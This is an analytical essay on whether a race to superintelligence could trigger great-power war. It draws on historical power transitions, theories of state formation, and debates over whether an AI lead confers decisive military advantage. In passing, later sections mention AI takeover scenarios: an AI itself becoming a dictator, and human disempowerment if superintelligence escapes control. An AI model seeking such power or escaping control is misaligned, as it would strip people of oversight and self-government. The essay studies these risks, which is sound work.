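Allison's table lists Germany in 1914 as the power rising against Britain. Germany's share of world manufacturing did rise from 4.8 per cent in 1860 to 14.8 per cent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6. But Levy argues in the roundtable that the Anglo-German naval race was basically over by 1912, and that German leaders saw Russia, relative to which Germany was declining, as the main threat.

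Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and the revolutionary unrest that followed, and in 1913 it announced a "grand program" to enlarge its army, which was expected to outnumber Germany's three to one by 1917. Germany's war plan relied on beating France in the six weeks that Russia would need to mobilise. The Belfer Center account explains that French money was building railways that would cut those six weeks to two. By about 1917, then, Germany could lose any hope of winning a war on two fronts.

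In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told an aide that the future belonged to Russia. After a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene.

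This case fits the theory of preventive war better than any other in the table, because the generals could see that their chance of winning would soon pass. German leaders acted partly out of fear of decline, but also because they worried that their one reliable ally would collapse if it did nothing. Levy adds that they feared Russia and France together, rather than Russia alone.

The shift in power also cannot explain the size of the First World War. Kim and Morrow point out that no government starts a war expecting it to be long and bloody, and that the biggest wars began as small ones. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia and spread because alliances and territorial disputes linked the great powers. In their view, power transitions set off wars, but other factors determine how far those wars spread.

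### Britain and the United States around 1900

The United States overtook Britain slowly. Its economy passed Britain's in the 1870s but did not pass the whole British Empire's until 1916, so the date of the overtaking shifts by about forty years depending on whether the empire is included. American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, from a low base.

British leaders noticed America's rise, and some expected it to lead to war. In late 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and a British colony, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote in January 1896 that a future war with America had become "something more than a possibility". By 1904 the head of the navy was advising that Britain would lose such a war so badly that preparing for it was a waste of time. Salisbury even regretted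 that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when he thought it could have cut the United States down to a manageable size.

Instead, Britain gave way to the United States over the border of Alaska and control of the future Panama Canal, among other things, and by the end of 1903 it had accepted American supremacy in the western hemisphere. Germany was a closer and more pressing danger, and Britain had no possible ally in the Americas. The concessions also didn't threaten Britain's survival, since none of them gave the United States the means to invade Britain or starve it.

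Power transition theorists explain the peace differently, arguing that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had built and only wanted a larger share of it. This may well be right, but it is hard to test because, as Levy notes, researchers still have no accepted way to measure a state's satisfaction. Without one, it is easy to call a rising power satisfied just because it did not fight. The bargaining theory does not require such a measure. It predicts peace under two conditions, both of which held in this case: power shifts slowly enough for the declining state to concede a little at a time, and the concessions do not give the rising state the power to threaten its survival.

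### The end of the Cold War

Allison counts the Cold War as a Soviet rise that the United States managed without fighting. By official figures, the Soviet economy grew by 7 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970. Paul Samuelson's best-selling textbook projected in the 1960s that it would overtake America's by the mid-1980s, but it never did. The end of the Cold War is a more revealing test of preventive war, because the Soviet Union was then the declining power.

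The Soviet Union declined slowly, then very fast. Its economic growth faded through the 1970s and 1980s. The communist governments of its eastern European allies fell within a few months in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Its leaders had seen the decline, though not how it would end. In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev warned colleagues that without a compromise the country would be pulled into an arms race it could not afford and would lose. A simple version of the theory would have predicted that the Soviet Union would attack while it still could.

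The Soviet Union also faced the commitment problem. In February 1990, during talks on German reunification, the American secretary of state, James Baker, assured Gorbachev that NATO, the American-led alliance, would not move one inch to the east. No treaty included the assurance, and historians disagree about whether Baker meant anything beyond East Germany. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The Soviet Union had relied on the goodwill of a stronger rival, and the theory predicts that a declining state will fear this kind of reliance.

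According to the Belfer Center, most historians credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace during the Cold War as a whole. At its end, the Soviet Union could lose its allies, its ideology and half its population without exposing Russia to conquest, because it still had thousands of warheads. Gorbachev also had little to gain by fighting, since the trouble was at home and a war could not have repaired the Soviet economy. We can't tell from one case how much of the peaceful outcome was due to Gorbachev personally. When hardliners tried to save the union in August 1991, they did so by trying to overthrow him, not by attacking the United States.

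### Are great powers becoming less violent?

In *Understanding change in times of crises* (2026), He, Wivel and colleagues use the end of the Cold War as their main evidence that the international balance can change without a great war. They argue that leaders expected quick victories before both world wars, but that nuclear weapons have removed that hope. Modern conventional weapons also favour the defender, which helps explain why Russia did not conquer Ukraine within a few months, as many experts had expected it to. Great powers therefore now compete for rank with tariffs, export controls and rival institutions, while smaller states have more freedom than before and are reluctant to join military blocs. He and colleagues think proxy wars and a serious crisis over Taiwan are possible, but a full-scale war between the United States and China is unlikely.

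There is little evidence from the period since 1945. Only one change in the balance between the greatest powers has run its course, and in that case the Soviet Union collapsed rather than overtaking the United States. The other peaceful case since 1945 in Allison's table is the rise of reunified Germany, an American ally that chose not to rearm to match its economic power.

The long peace since 1945 is not much of a guide either. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts at least one or two general wars a century since 1500, each drawing in most of the great powers. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one would be between 20 and 44 per cent. Levy also finds that great-power wars became more destructive as they became rarer. The trend towards fewer wars started well before nuclear weapons. The share of time that the great powers spent at war fell from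 71 per cent in the eighteenth century to 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914, but a forecast made from that trend in 1913 would have missed the First World War.

Some of their reasons are stronger than others. Fearon examined European wars for *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* and found only mixed support for the idea that war is more likely when weapons favour the attacker. One fact in its favour was that major powers had kept the peace since nuclear weapons appeared. The case for optimism therefore rests much more on nuclear deterrence than on conventional weapons. It is also stronger than the number of cases suggests, because American and Soviet leaders backed away from several dangerous crises.

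He and his colleagues say that a foolproof offensive weapon could upset their argument if a single power or coalition monopolised it. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so quickly. But such a monopoly is a premise of the argument about superintelligence, so their optimism on the disputed point depends on how fast AI spreads, not on the historical record.

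### A shift that takes months

Adjusted for differences in prices, China's economy has been larger than America's since 2017. No war followed, and hardly anyone experienced the moment as a turning point. At market prices the shift has been slow and is still under way. America's share of world output fell from about 40 per cent in 1960 to 26.5 per cent in 2024, while China's rose from 4 to 16.6 per cent, according to He et al. Nearly all the evidence on overtaking comes from shifts at about this pace, so it cannot provide a probability of war for one that might take months.

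A few cases come closer. When Columbus returned from his first voyage in 1493, Spain's prospects improved quite suddenly, and rumours spread that the Portuguese king was preparing a fleet to seize the new islands. The two crowns settled the matter by treaty in 1494. Neither could easily afford a war, and both feared the pope, who could excommunicate a Catholic king and so served as something like an outside enforcer. The United States and China have no such enforcer. Spain and Portugal also had time, since it took decades to discover how much land was at stake.

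Japan in 1941 is a more worrying precedent. Allison lists Japan as a rising power, but by that summer its leaders were facing a sudden decline. Japan imported almost all its oil, and in August the United States cut off the supply. Each month of waiting would have drained the reserves the navy needed to fight. In December Japan attacked a country whose economy was several times larger. Dean Acheson, an American official who later became secretary of state, reflected that officials in Washington had foreseen Japan's hostility but not the enormous risks its leaders would accept. Japan's leaders thought their regime's survival was at stake, and a government that thinks so may attack even when it is likely to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because an embargo is not a technological breakthrough and Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China.

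The speed of decline was only part of what made 1914 and 1941 dangerous. Levy proposes in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the motive for preventive war grows with how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, and how likely it thinks a later war is. Soviet leaders saw their position collapse within two years, but they had little reason to expect an American invasion. A rapid lead in AI would therefore be most dangerous if the other government believed that the gap would be enormous and that its rival would use it.

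Experiments can compare large and small shifts in power, which history rarely allows. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising player made offers and a declining player accepted them or fought. Declining players started fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also made war less likely. The stakes in a laboratory are trivial next to those of a real war, but the effect of repeated play matters for superintelligence because a state that gained a permanent advantage within months might face no later rounds.

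The declining state would also have to recognise the danger in time. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that leading powers often fail to stop a challenger because they cannot identify it early enough, especially if it is careful to accommodate them. It took Salisbury decades after the American Civil War to understand what it had meant for Britain. In a race lasting months, a government that slow would recognise the danger too late to attack, and a government that feared being too late might attack on weak evidence.

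## Do new constitutional orders of states come only through war?

Allison's cases are about which state leads, while Bobbitt, in *The Shield of Achilles* (2002), writes about changes in the form of the state and ties them much more tightly to war. In his account, five forms of the state have dominated in turn since the Renaissance, each after prevailing in a long war between coalitions of great powers. If Bobbitt is right, and if superintelligence changes the form of the state, a great war would be the usual way for that to happen.

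### From a new weapon to a new kind of state

Bobbitt thinks of law and strategy as the inner and outer faces of the state, so that a deep change in one forces a change in the other. What sets one constitutional order apart from the next is its claim to legitimacy, meaning the reason its rulers give for why people should obey them. A new order typically takes over in four steps:

1. A military innovation makes existing states vulnerable and favours a state organised in a new way.
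2. Some state reorganises itself, and its competitors copy it or fall behind.
3. An epochal war, a coalition war that may last for decades, decides which form of state prevails.
4. A peace congress writes rules for all states, including the terms on which a government counts as legitimate.

The table takes the book's wars and dates from Patterson's *The New Leviathan* (2003) and a summary of the book's other claims from Schroeder's *A Papier-Maché Fortress*.

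| Form of state | Claim to legitimacy | Military innovation | Epochal war | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princely state | The state gives authority to the ruling family | Mobile artillery | Hapsburg-Valois wars, 1515–1555 | Augsburg, 1555 |
| Kingly state | The ruling family gives authority to the state | Muskets, long sieges, standing armies | Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | Westphalia, 1648 |
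| Territorial state | It manages the country efficiently | Professional armies and limited wars | Wars of Louis XIV, 1667–1713 | Utrecht, 1713 |
| State-nation | It forges a national identity | Mass conscription | Wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, 1792–1815 | Vienna, 1815 |
| Nation-state | It improves the nation's welfare | Industrial, total war | Long War, 1914–1990 | Versailles, 1919, and Paris, 1990 |

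A state-nation, such as Napoleon's France, calls on a people to serve the state, while a nation-state promises that the state will serve the people. Bobbitt gives the name "the Long War" to both world wars, the Bolshevik Revolution, the Spanish Civil War, the wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Cold War. He treats them as one war because, in his view, it remained unsettled throughout whether the nation-state would be fascist, communist or parliamentary.

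A settlement can also lead to the next conflict. The American constitution of 1789 protected slavery, over which the Civil War was later fought, and Bobbitt thinks that the settlements of Westphalia, Vienna and Versailles likewise set the terms of the wars that followed them.

### Guns, fortresses and the state that could pay for them

The first row shows how the theory is meant to work. In 1494 Charles VIII of France marched into Italy with bronze cannon light enough to keep up with his army. Italian cities relied on tall, thin walls that kept out ladders but shattered under cannon fire. Machiavelli wrote in 1519, in a passage Patterson quotes from the book, that artillery could destroy any wall, however thick, in a few days.

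Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed with earth, and angled bastions from which the defenders' own guns could cover every approach. The new fortresses worked, but they were extremely expensive and needed large garrisons. Siena began building a ring of them in the 1550s but ran out of money before finishing, and could not afford to hire an army to relieve it. The city surrendered in 1555 and lost its independence.

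According to *Bobbitt on Bobbitt*, the rich but weak city-states of Italy now needed abler officials, more binding alliances and more money for mercenaries. A prince could not meet these needs from his household purse. He needed permanent offices that would go on collecting taxes and paying debts after he died, and so a state distinct from himself. The new state also helped with a problem that had little to do with cannon, which was that many Italian rulers had weak claims to rule. The Sforza family, for example, had taken Milan by force in 1450. Holding office in a permanent state gave such a family an authority that its ancestry did not. Bobbitt accepts that both strategy and this need for legitimacy shaped the princely state.

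If the story starts fifty years earlier, constitutional change led to new weapons rather than the other way around. Charles VIII could afford the artillery that frightened Italy because French kings had acquired a permanent tax in 1439 and a standing army in 1445, during the last stage of the Hundred Years War. The guns also did not force every state into the same form of government. Venice faced the same cannon and built the same kind of fortress, but remained a republic until 1797.

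Bobbitt agrees that the cause can run in either direction. His example of the reverse is the French Revolution, which left France without the officers to fight in the disciplined eighteenth-century style but with a huge number of untrained, passionate nationalists. French generals invented tactics to suit them. The most defensible reading of the Italian case is that artillery made it harder for states to survive, while existing institutions determined which ones could. This is a weaker claim than that weapons make constitutions. Allowing the cause to run either way also makes the theory hard to refute, since either order of events would seem to confirm it.

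### The market-state and the next epochal war

Bobbitt thinks the innovations that won the Long War are now undermining the nation-state. Weapons of mass destruction make it pointless to defend a border, global finance takes control of the currency away from governments, and modern communications carry foreign culture past any censor. Epidemics and environmental damage also cross borders, and human rights law binds governments that never agreed to it. He forecasts that the nation-state will be replaced by the market-state, whose rulers promise to maximise people's opportunities but no longer guarantee their welfare. He saw early signs in volunteer armies, training schemes that replaced unemployment pay, and governments' use of private contractors.

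If the old pattern holds, the new order will bring another epochal war. Bobbitt concludes that "we can shape this war, even if we cannot avoid it". It might be a general cataclysm or a long series of small conflicts, and he hoped for the latter. If the great powers intervened together against terrorism and mass atrocity, as they eventually did in the former Yugoslavia, they might work out rules for the new society of states in the process. So even Bobbitt does not hold that a new order requires the great powers to fight each other, though he feared that a cataclysmic war might come in the early decades of this century if they failed to cooperate.

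Events since 2002 have gone against Bobbitt's forecast. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription, whose abolition he counted as a sign of the market-state. The great powers no longer intervene together, and the United States has raised tariffs sharply. The tariffs could fit the mercantile type, one of Bobbitt's three types of market-state, which protects its industries, but a theory that has room for both free trade and protectionism predicts very little about trade. Hirst had already objected, in *Hirst on Bobbitt*, that states with very open economies, such as Denmark and the Netherlands, spend heavily on welfare because their citizens need protection from foreign shocks.

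### Do the wars fit the periods?

Some of the table's entries don't match the events well. The Peace of Augsburg settled a religious dispute between the emperor and the Lutheran princes of Germany. The Hapsburgs and the French kings made their own peace four years later, at Cateau-Cambrésis, and their wars had started in 1494, not 1515. Versailles came five years into the Long War, which Bobbitt counts as lasting seventy-six years. The table omits the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, in which the great powers fought in Europe, North America and India, because no new form of state followed it. Bobbitt also calls the Long War the sixth epochal war in one passage, though his list has five.

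The great powers also fought so constantly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that almost any change in the state would have happened close to a long war. Testing the theory requires comparing periods with and without a great war, a comparison also missing from Allison's list.

Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, calls Bobbitt's book "error strewn" and unreliable on fact and interpretation. He admits that his is a minority view and that he cannot present the full evidence in a short review. Gopal Balakrishnan, in New Left Review, objects to the book's politics, reading it as the most systematic theory yet of American military intervention. Bobbitt worked on the National Security Council under Bill Clinton and admired Clinton's interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. That does not make him wrong, but a theory that treats some war as inevitable makes it easier to recommend small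 wars.

Hirst argues that Bobbitt's Long War holds together only if Germany was already in some sense fascist in 1914, which he finds implausible given that its leaders were Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. He doubts that Hitler would have come to power without the crash of 1929. He therefore sees one war from 1914 to 1945, which the United States won, and a separate Cold War that rested on that victory. He also thinks that Bobbitt draws too many distinctions, because the basic form since the seventeenth century has been the sovereign territorial state, and nation-states are a later version of it. On that view, Bobbitt has perhaps two changes of order to generalise from instead of five.

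Bobbitt answered in a debate with Hirst that openDemocracy published as *America first*. He conceded that epochal wars begin for ordinary reasons, such as ambition, fear of decline and collapsing alliances. At some point, he said, they ignite something deep in the constitutions of the states fighting them, which is why they flare up again after they seem to be over. This reply preserves the idea of the Long War but weakens it as a guide to when wars will start. If the constitutional question takes hold only after fighting has begun, a coming change in the form of the state is no reason to expect a war, though it is a reason to expect that a war that began over Taiwan, for example, would be very hard to end.

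### Taxes, soldiers and rights

The Wilson Quarterly's *Nature of State* places Bobbitt in the tradition of Otto Hintze, a German historian who studied how conflict between states shapes their internal organisation. The American sociologist Charles Tilly worked in the same tradition, but his account, unlike Bobbitt's, does not rely on epochs or peace congresses. His best-known sentence, from 1975, is that war made the state and the state made war.

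Tilly's mechanism, set out most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), is mostly about money. A ruler who wants to fight, or fears an attack, needs soldiers, food and weapons. To fund them he needs tax collectors, and then courts and clerks to deal with people who will not pay. These offices survive the war and make the next one easier to fight. Rulers who fail at this lose their land to those who succeed. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

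Rulers did this in different ways, depending on what there was to tax. In Russia, which had few cities and little money, the tsars relied on force and bound peasants to the land. Venice and the Dutch Republic borrowed from their merchants and gave them a large share in government. France and England combined the two methods, and their kind of state prevailed because it could raise large armies from its own population. Tilly's theory can thus explain why Venice remained a republic even though it faced the same cannon as other states, which Bobbitt's theory has difficulty explaining.

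Tilly also explains how ordinary people won concessions from rulers who needed their taxes and military service. People could resist, hide their grain or desert, so rulers found it easier to bargain. In return, rulers conceded parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions. A late example is Britain in 1918, when Parliament, after conscripting millions of men, gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and most women over 30. The war was not the only cause, since campaigners had demanded votes for women for decades, but it made it very hard to deny the vote to men who had fought in the trenches.

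In this theory, preparing for war causes much of the change in the state, so a long and expensive rivalry could change the state even if the rivals never fought.

### Winners that limit their own power

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asks what a state does when winning a great war suddenly leaves it far more powerful than any other. It can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their own quarrels, or try to use its advantage to build a lasting order. Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted winner will try to build an order and accept limits on its own power.

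The limits are useful to the winner because weaker states fear that it will bully or abandon them. If it binds itself to institutions in which they have a voice, they have less reason to resist it or to form alliances against it. The winner gives up some of what it could take now in exchange for favourable rules that may outlast its superiority. Suppose a winner could take 80 of the 100 units of benefit available each decade for three decades, but would then decline and get only 40 per decade for the next three, for a total of 360. Rules that gave it 65 per decade would bring it 390 over the same six decades.

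Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In 1814, as Beran (2002) recounts in *Soldiers of the State*, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to maintain their alliance after Napoleon's defeat to keep the peace. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson designed the League of Nations, but the American Senate rejected membership. The settlement after 1945 went furthest. The United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and to its trading partners through the International Monetary Fund and other bodies. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more credibly because foreigners can watch and lobby an open government. Hirst, who is not a follower of Ikenberry, gives a similar account of 1945, in which the United States offered other countries membership and benefits, whereas the Nazis and Soviets treated other states as vassals.

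Ikenberry's theory concerns rules between states rather than the form of the state, and he does not claim that a new order requires a war. War matters to him because it destroys the old rules and leaves one state on top. A breakthrough in superintelligence might do both without a war. But in his theory the winner restrains itself because it expects to decline. In the example, a state sure of keeping its advantage for all six decades would take 80 each decade, 480 in total, and would have no reason to accept rules that gave it 390. Applying the theory to superintelligence is an inference, not Ikenberry's own argument, but it leads to the same commitment problem that Delaney found by another route.

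### New orders without a great-power war

Several changes in the form of the state, including the nation-state's promise of welfare, happened without any war between great powers. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, both in peacetime and decades before the Long War began in 1914. By Bobbitt's own account, the nation-state already existed by then, and the Long War determined which version of it would prevail.

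Decolonisation is a more awkward case for him. Some colonies, such as Algeria, won independence only through terrible wars, but the great powers did not fight each other over the end of empire. The Second World War had, however, left Britain and France too poor to keep their colonies for long. The same war helped bring about the European Union, whose members have signed treaties since 1957 handing over control of trade and, in many cases, of their currency. In both cases a great war weakened the old order, but governments worked out the new one in peacetime.

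Between 1989 and 1991, elected governments replaced communist ones across eastern Europe, in Poland after round-table negotiations. The Charter of Paris of 1990 declared democracy the only legitimate form of government on the continent. Bobbitt counts this as the peace congress that ended the Long War, but American and Soviet armies had not fought each other. If forty years of armed stand-off count as a war, then the claim that new orders come through war is nearly true by definition, and it does little to help predict whether the next one will involve fighting between great powers.

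New forms of state have not come only through war. But great wars have often ended the old order and spread the new one widely, and before 1945 this was how it usually happened.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Neither Bobbitt's book nor Tilly's deals with superintelligence, but Tilly's argument about bargaining can be extended to it. If rulers conceded rights because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, rulers who could use machines to fight and work would have less reason to keep conceding them. Their revenue would come from the machines' owners, so they would have to bargain with a few AI companies, much as the Dutch Republic did with its merchants, or take the companies over.

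Writers on AI have made parts of this argument. *Liberty by Design* points out that governments now depend on people who can refuse an order or tell the public about it, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. In August 1991, for instance, the Soviet hardliners' coup collapsed partly because members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. A commander with a fully automated army would not face such refusals. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a government that uses AI to watch and predict its population so well that political opposition becomes impossible, and treats this as a separate danger from a company's owner, or the AI itself, becoming the dictator.

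Such writers differ on how likely this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho considers whether AGI could radically concentrate the world's economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, an improbable and very bad outcome. He thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman note that only a well-resourced state that controls AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build the first superintelligence, and argue that an international race to build it would undermine liberal democracy.

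States that live on oil offer a rough comparison, because they too can raise money without much help from their citizens. Saudi Arabia's rulers collect no income tax from their subjects' wages and allow no national elections. Norway also has enormous oil revenues, but it was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 without taking away anyone's vote. Rights can outlast the bargain that produced them, at least when courts, parties and habits already protect them. But Norway still needs its people to work, and its police and soldiers are still people, so the comparison is too weak to be reassuring.

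Bobbitt's list suggests some grounds on which a government could then claim to be obeyed, though applying them here is guesswork. Rulers could promise a share of the wealth that machines create, which would be the nation-state's promise of welfare on a far larger scale. They could claim, like the territorial state, to manage the country efficiently, arguing that a superintelligence makes better decisions than voters do. They could also offer protection from a rival's superintelligence. Each claim might persuade people, but none gives them a way to remove a government that breaks its promise. A government could keep the older claim, that it rules by consent, only if citizens retained some power over the machines.

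In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people face two opposite dangers, anarchy and a ruler whom nobody can restrain. A republican constitution guards against both by dividing power so that those who hold it check each other. Deudney's main example was the early United States, whose founders united thirteen armed states without giving any state, or the central government, enough force to dominate the others. Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Superpowers* (2024) applies this republican tradition to the control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay alongside others which warn that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

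Deudney's earlier book implies that a superintelligence under one president would be dangerous to Americans as well as to China, even if it were aligned. The remedy would be to divide control, for example by requiring a court and a legislature, and perhaps other governments, to agree to certain uses. This is an inference from the book's general theory. Dividing control would be difficult, because a government that thinks it is in a race will resist anything that slows its decisions.

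*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian system faces no domestic penalty for concentrating power. A democracy that centralised its AI would therefore be competing on its rival's terms. This may be true of a rivalry lasting decades, but it is less convincing for a race of a year or two, since the United States built the atomic bomb in about three years through the secret, centralised Manhattan Project.

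A change in the form of the state could affect the risk of war in several ways, though these are all inferred. With an automated army, the people who decide on war would lose less by fighting. If one player's costs in Fearon's $100 game fell from $20 to $5, the least that player would accept would rise from $30 to $45, and the range of deals acceptable to both players would shrink from $40 to $25. Governments would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, but voters and conscripts would do less to restrain them from smaller wars that might spread.

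The stakes might also rise, because a government that expected its rival to impose a different kind of state on it would have more to lose than territory. China's ruling party could reasonably doubt that it would survive in a world order set by an America with superintelligence, and American leaders could have the same fear about an order set by China. Bobbitt thinks conflicts of this sort are the hardest to end.

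But his sequence might break down altogether, because it depends on rivals surviving and having time to copy the leader. Sixty-one years passed between the French invasion of Italy and the Peace of Augsburg, long enough for other rulers to copy the new guns, fortresses and offices. If one state gained a decisive advantage within months, its rivals would have no chance to copy it, and the winner could set the rules for everyone without calling a congress.

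## Would superintelligence give one state a decisive military advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). That is a very high standard, which even the American-led coalition that crushed Iraq's army in 1991 did not meet. But a smaller advantage could still frighten a state's rivals. If AI allowed the United States to win any war over Taiwan with few losses, China would have a great deal to fear, even if the United States could never conquer China itself. People who disagree about superintelligence and war often have different levels of advantage in mind.

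### From faster research to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for a decisive advantage in three steps. First, an intelligence explosion widens the lead of the state with the best AI. That state then uses AI to develop and produce new weapons. Finally, it disables its rivals' forces, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI projects, which makes its lead permanent.

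The second step could happen in several ways, and some would take much longer than others. Cyber operations need little new hardware. An AI that found software flaws faster than defenders could fix them might shut down an enemy's radar, communications and supply systems. New biological weapons or missile defences would need laboratories and tests. Drone swarms would need factories, so automating industry matters as much as design. If robots could build more robot factories, a state might produce far more drones than any rival could.

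The argument also assumes that the state can control its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect equally rapid progress but doubt this assumption predict human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its main steps are:

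1. Superintelligence would give a state billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is enough to crush a large army.
3. So a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive.
4. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

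For the first step, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the twentieth century sped up, with armies going from horses and trenches to nuclear missiles within about five years. His evidence for the second step is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

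A century of progress in a decade is ten times the ordinary pace, so a one-year lead is worth 10 years of ordinary progress, a two-year lead 20 and a three-year lead 30. The Gulf War comparison therefore supports the claim for leads of two or three years but not for a lead of one. For a six-month lead to be worth 25 years, AI would have to make military research 50 times as fast.

Aschenbrenner gives a different reason why a lead of months might be enough. He suggests that the first superintelligences could paralyze an enemy's forces by hacking them, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers. This is more speculative, because the rival could defend itself with advanced AI only a few months behind the leader's.

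### Did technology win the Gulf War?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks technology explains only part of the coalition's victory. In *Victory Misplaced* (1996), he pointed out that some US Marines fought in tanks designed around 1960, without the new sights, and also suffered very few losses. The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. Their best troops piled up sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave little protection and showed the Americans where they were, and they posted too few lookouts. When analysts simulated one of the battles without the Iraqi mistakes, American losses rose sharply. Biddle concluded that better weapons greatly increase the penalty for fighting badly.

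Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that since 1900, armies that disperse, hide and use their infantry, tanks and artillery together have been much harder to destroy, even for an enemy with superior weapons. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but they still failed to break through a deep German defence near Caen.

If Biddle is right, a state with a 25-year technological lead might crush one army but only hurt another. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it is hard to know which kind of army it has. But Biddle's evidence comes from wars in which soldiers could hide effectively. If superintelligence could coordinate millions of cheap sensors and drones, hiding might stop working.

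### What intelligence cannot do

Alex Weisiger, another political scientist, doubts that even a perfect strategist could win easily, because armies learn to be unpredictable (Weisiger 2025, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker who cannot see the defenders will find the unguarded pass half the time, however intelligent it is. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a similar gamble. If the Allies had noticed sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have cut the German army off. An AI might have picked the same plan, but it would still have been gambling. But an attacker who can see which pass is unguarded wins every time, so an AI's military value may depend more on how much it can observe than on how well it reasons.

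Weisiger thinks AI could outperform people most clearly in cyber operations. Even there, states protect critical systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, and no AI can reliably reach them, although this protection can still fail if someone plugs in an infected drive. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, but it has not disabled the country.

He also expects rivals to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weapons at the front don't survive long, so even an army with brilliant AI would depend on how quickly its factories could replace them. Much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about industry, since Aschenbrenner would answer that robots will run the factories and build more of them.

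Weisiger is also writing about AGI rather than superintelligence. His argument is strongest against the idea that AI would win by making better or faster decisions with roughly today's weapons. It applies less well to weapons that nobody has thought of yet, since the defences that stop tanks and drones may be useless against them.

### Six months ahead

How much a lead in AI is worth in war depends on how long it lasts, how fast progress is in the meantime and how long it takes to turn designs into working forces. Suppose a state gets an AI that speeds up military research tenfold, six months before its rival does. In those six months it makes

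0.5 × 10 = 5 years

of ordinary progress. But suppose it then needs three years to build the new weapons, deliver them and train people to use them. When they are ready, the rival will have had the same AI for two and a half of those three years.

The rival could spend that time designing countermeasures or building the same weapons. If it can build as fast as the leader, it will have them about six months later. The leader's forces would always be more advanced, but only by five years of ordinary progress, compared with 20 or 30 years in the Gulf War.

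The result depends heavily on the assumption that production and training take three years. The United States chose the design for its F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. A cyber weapon might take only a month to prepare, so the leader could use it five months before the rival had comparable AI. And if AI sped up production and training tenfold, as well as research, the three years would shrink to less than four months, and the leader would have its new weapons before the rival had the AI. The case for a decisive advantage from a short lead therefore depends either on software or on AI speeding up production and training as much as research.

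Armies also need time to learn how to use new weapons. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, when it had about fifty and many broke down. It did not attack with hundreds at once until November 1917, at Cambrai, and the Germans won back most of the ground they had lost within weeks. An army might learn faster from simulated battles, but only to the extent that the simulations were accurate.

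Jeffrey Ding extends the point about slow adoption from armies to whole economies, arguing in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them widely rather than by inventing them. Before 1914 Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy partly because it trained large numbers of engineers who could put new machinery to use across many industries. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades. Electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues similarly that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage and that China is probably ahead in putting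 AI to use.

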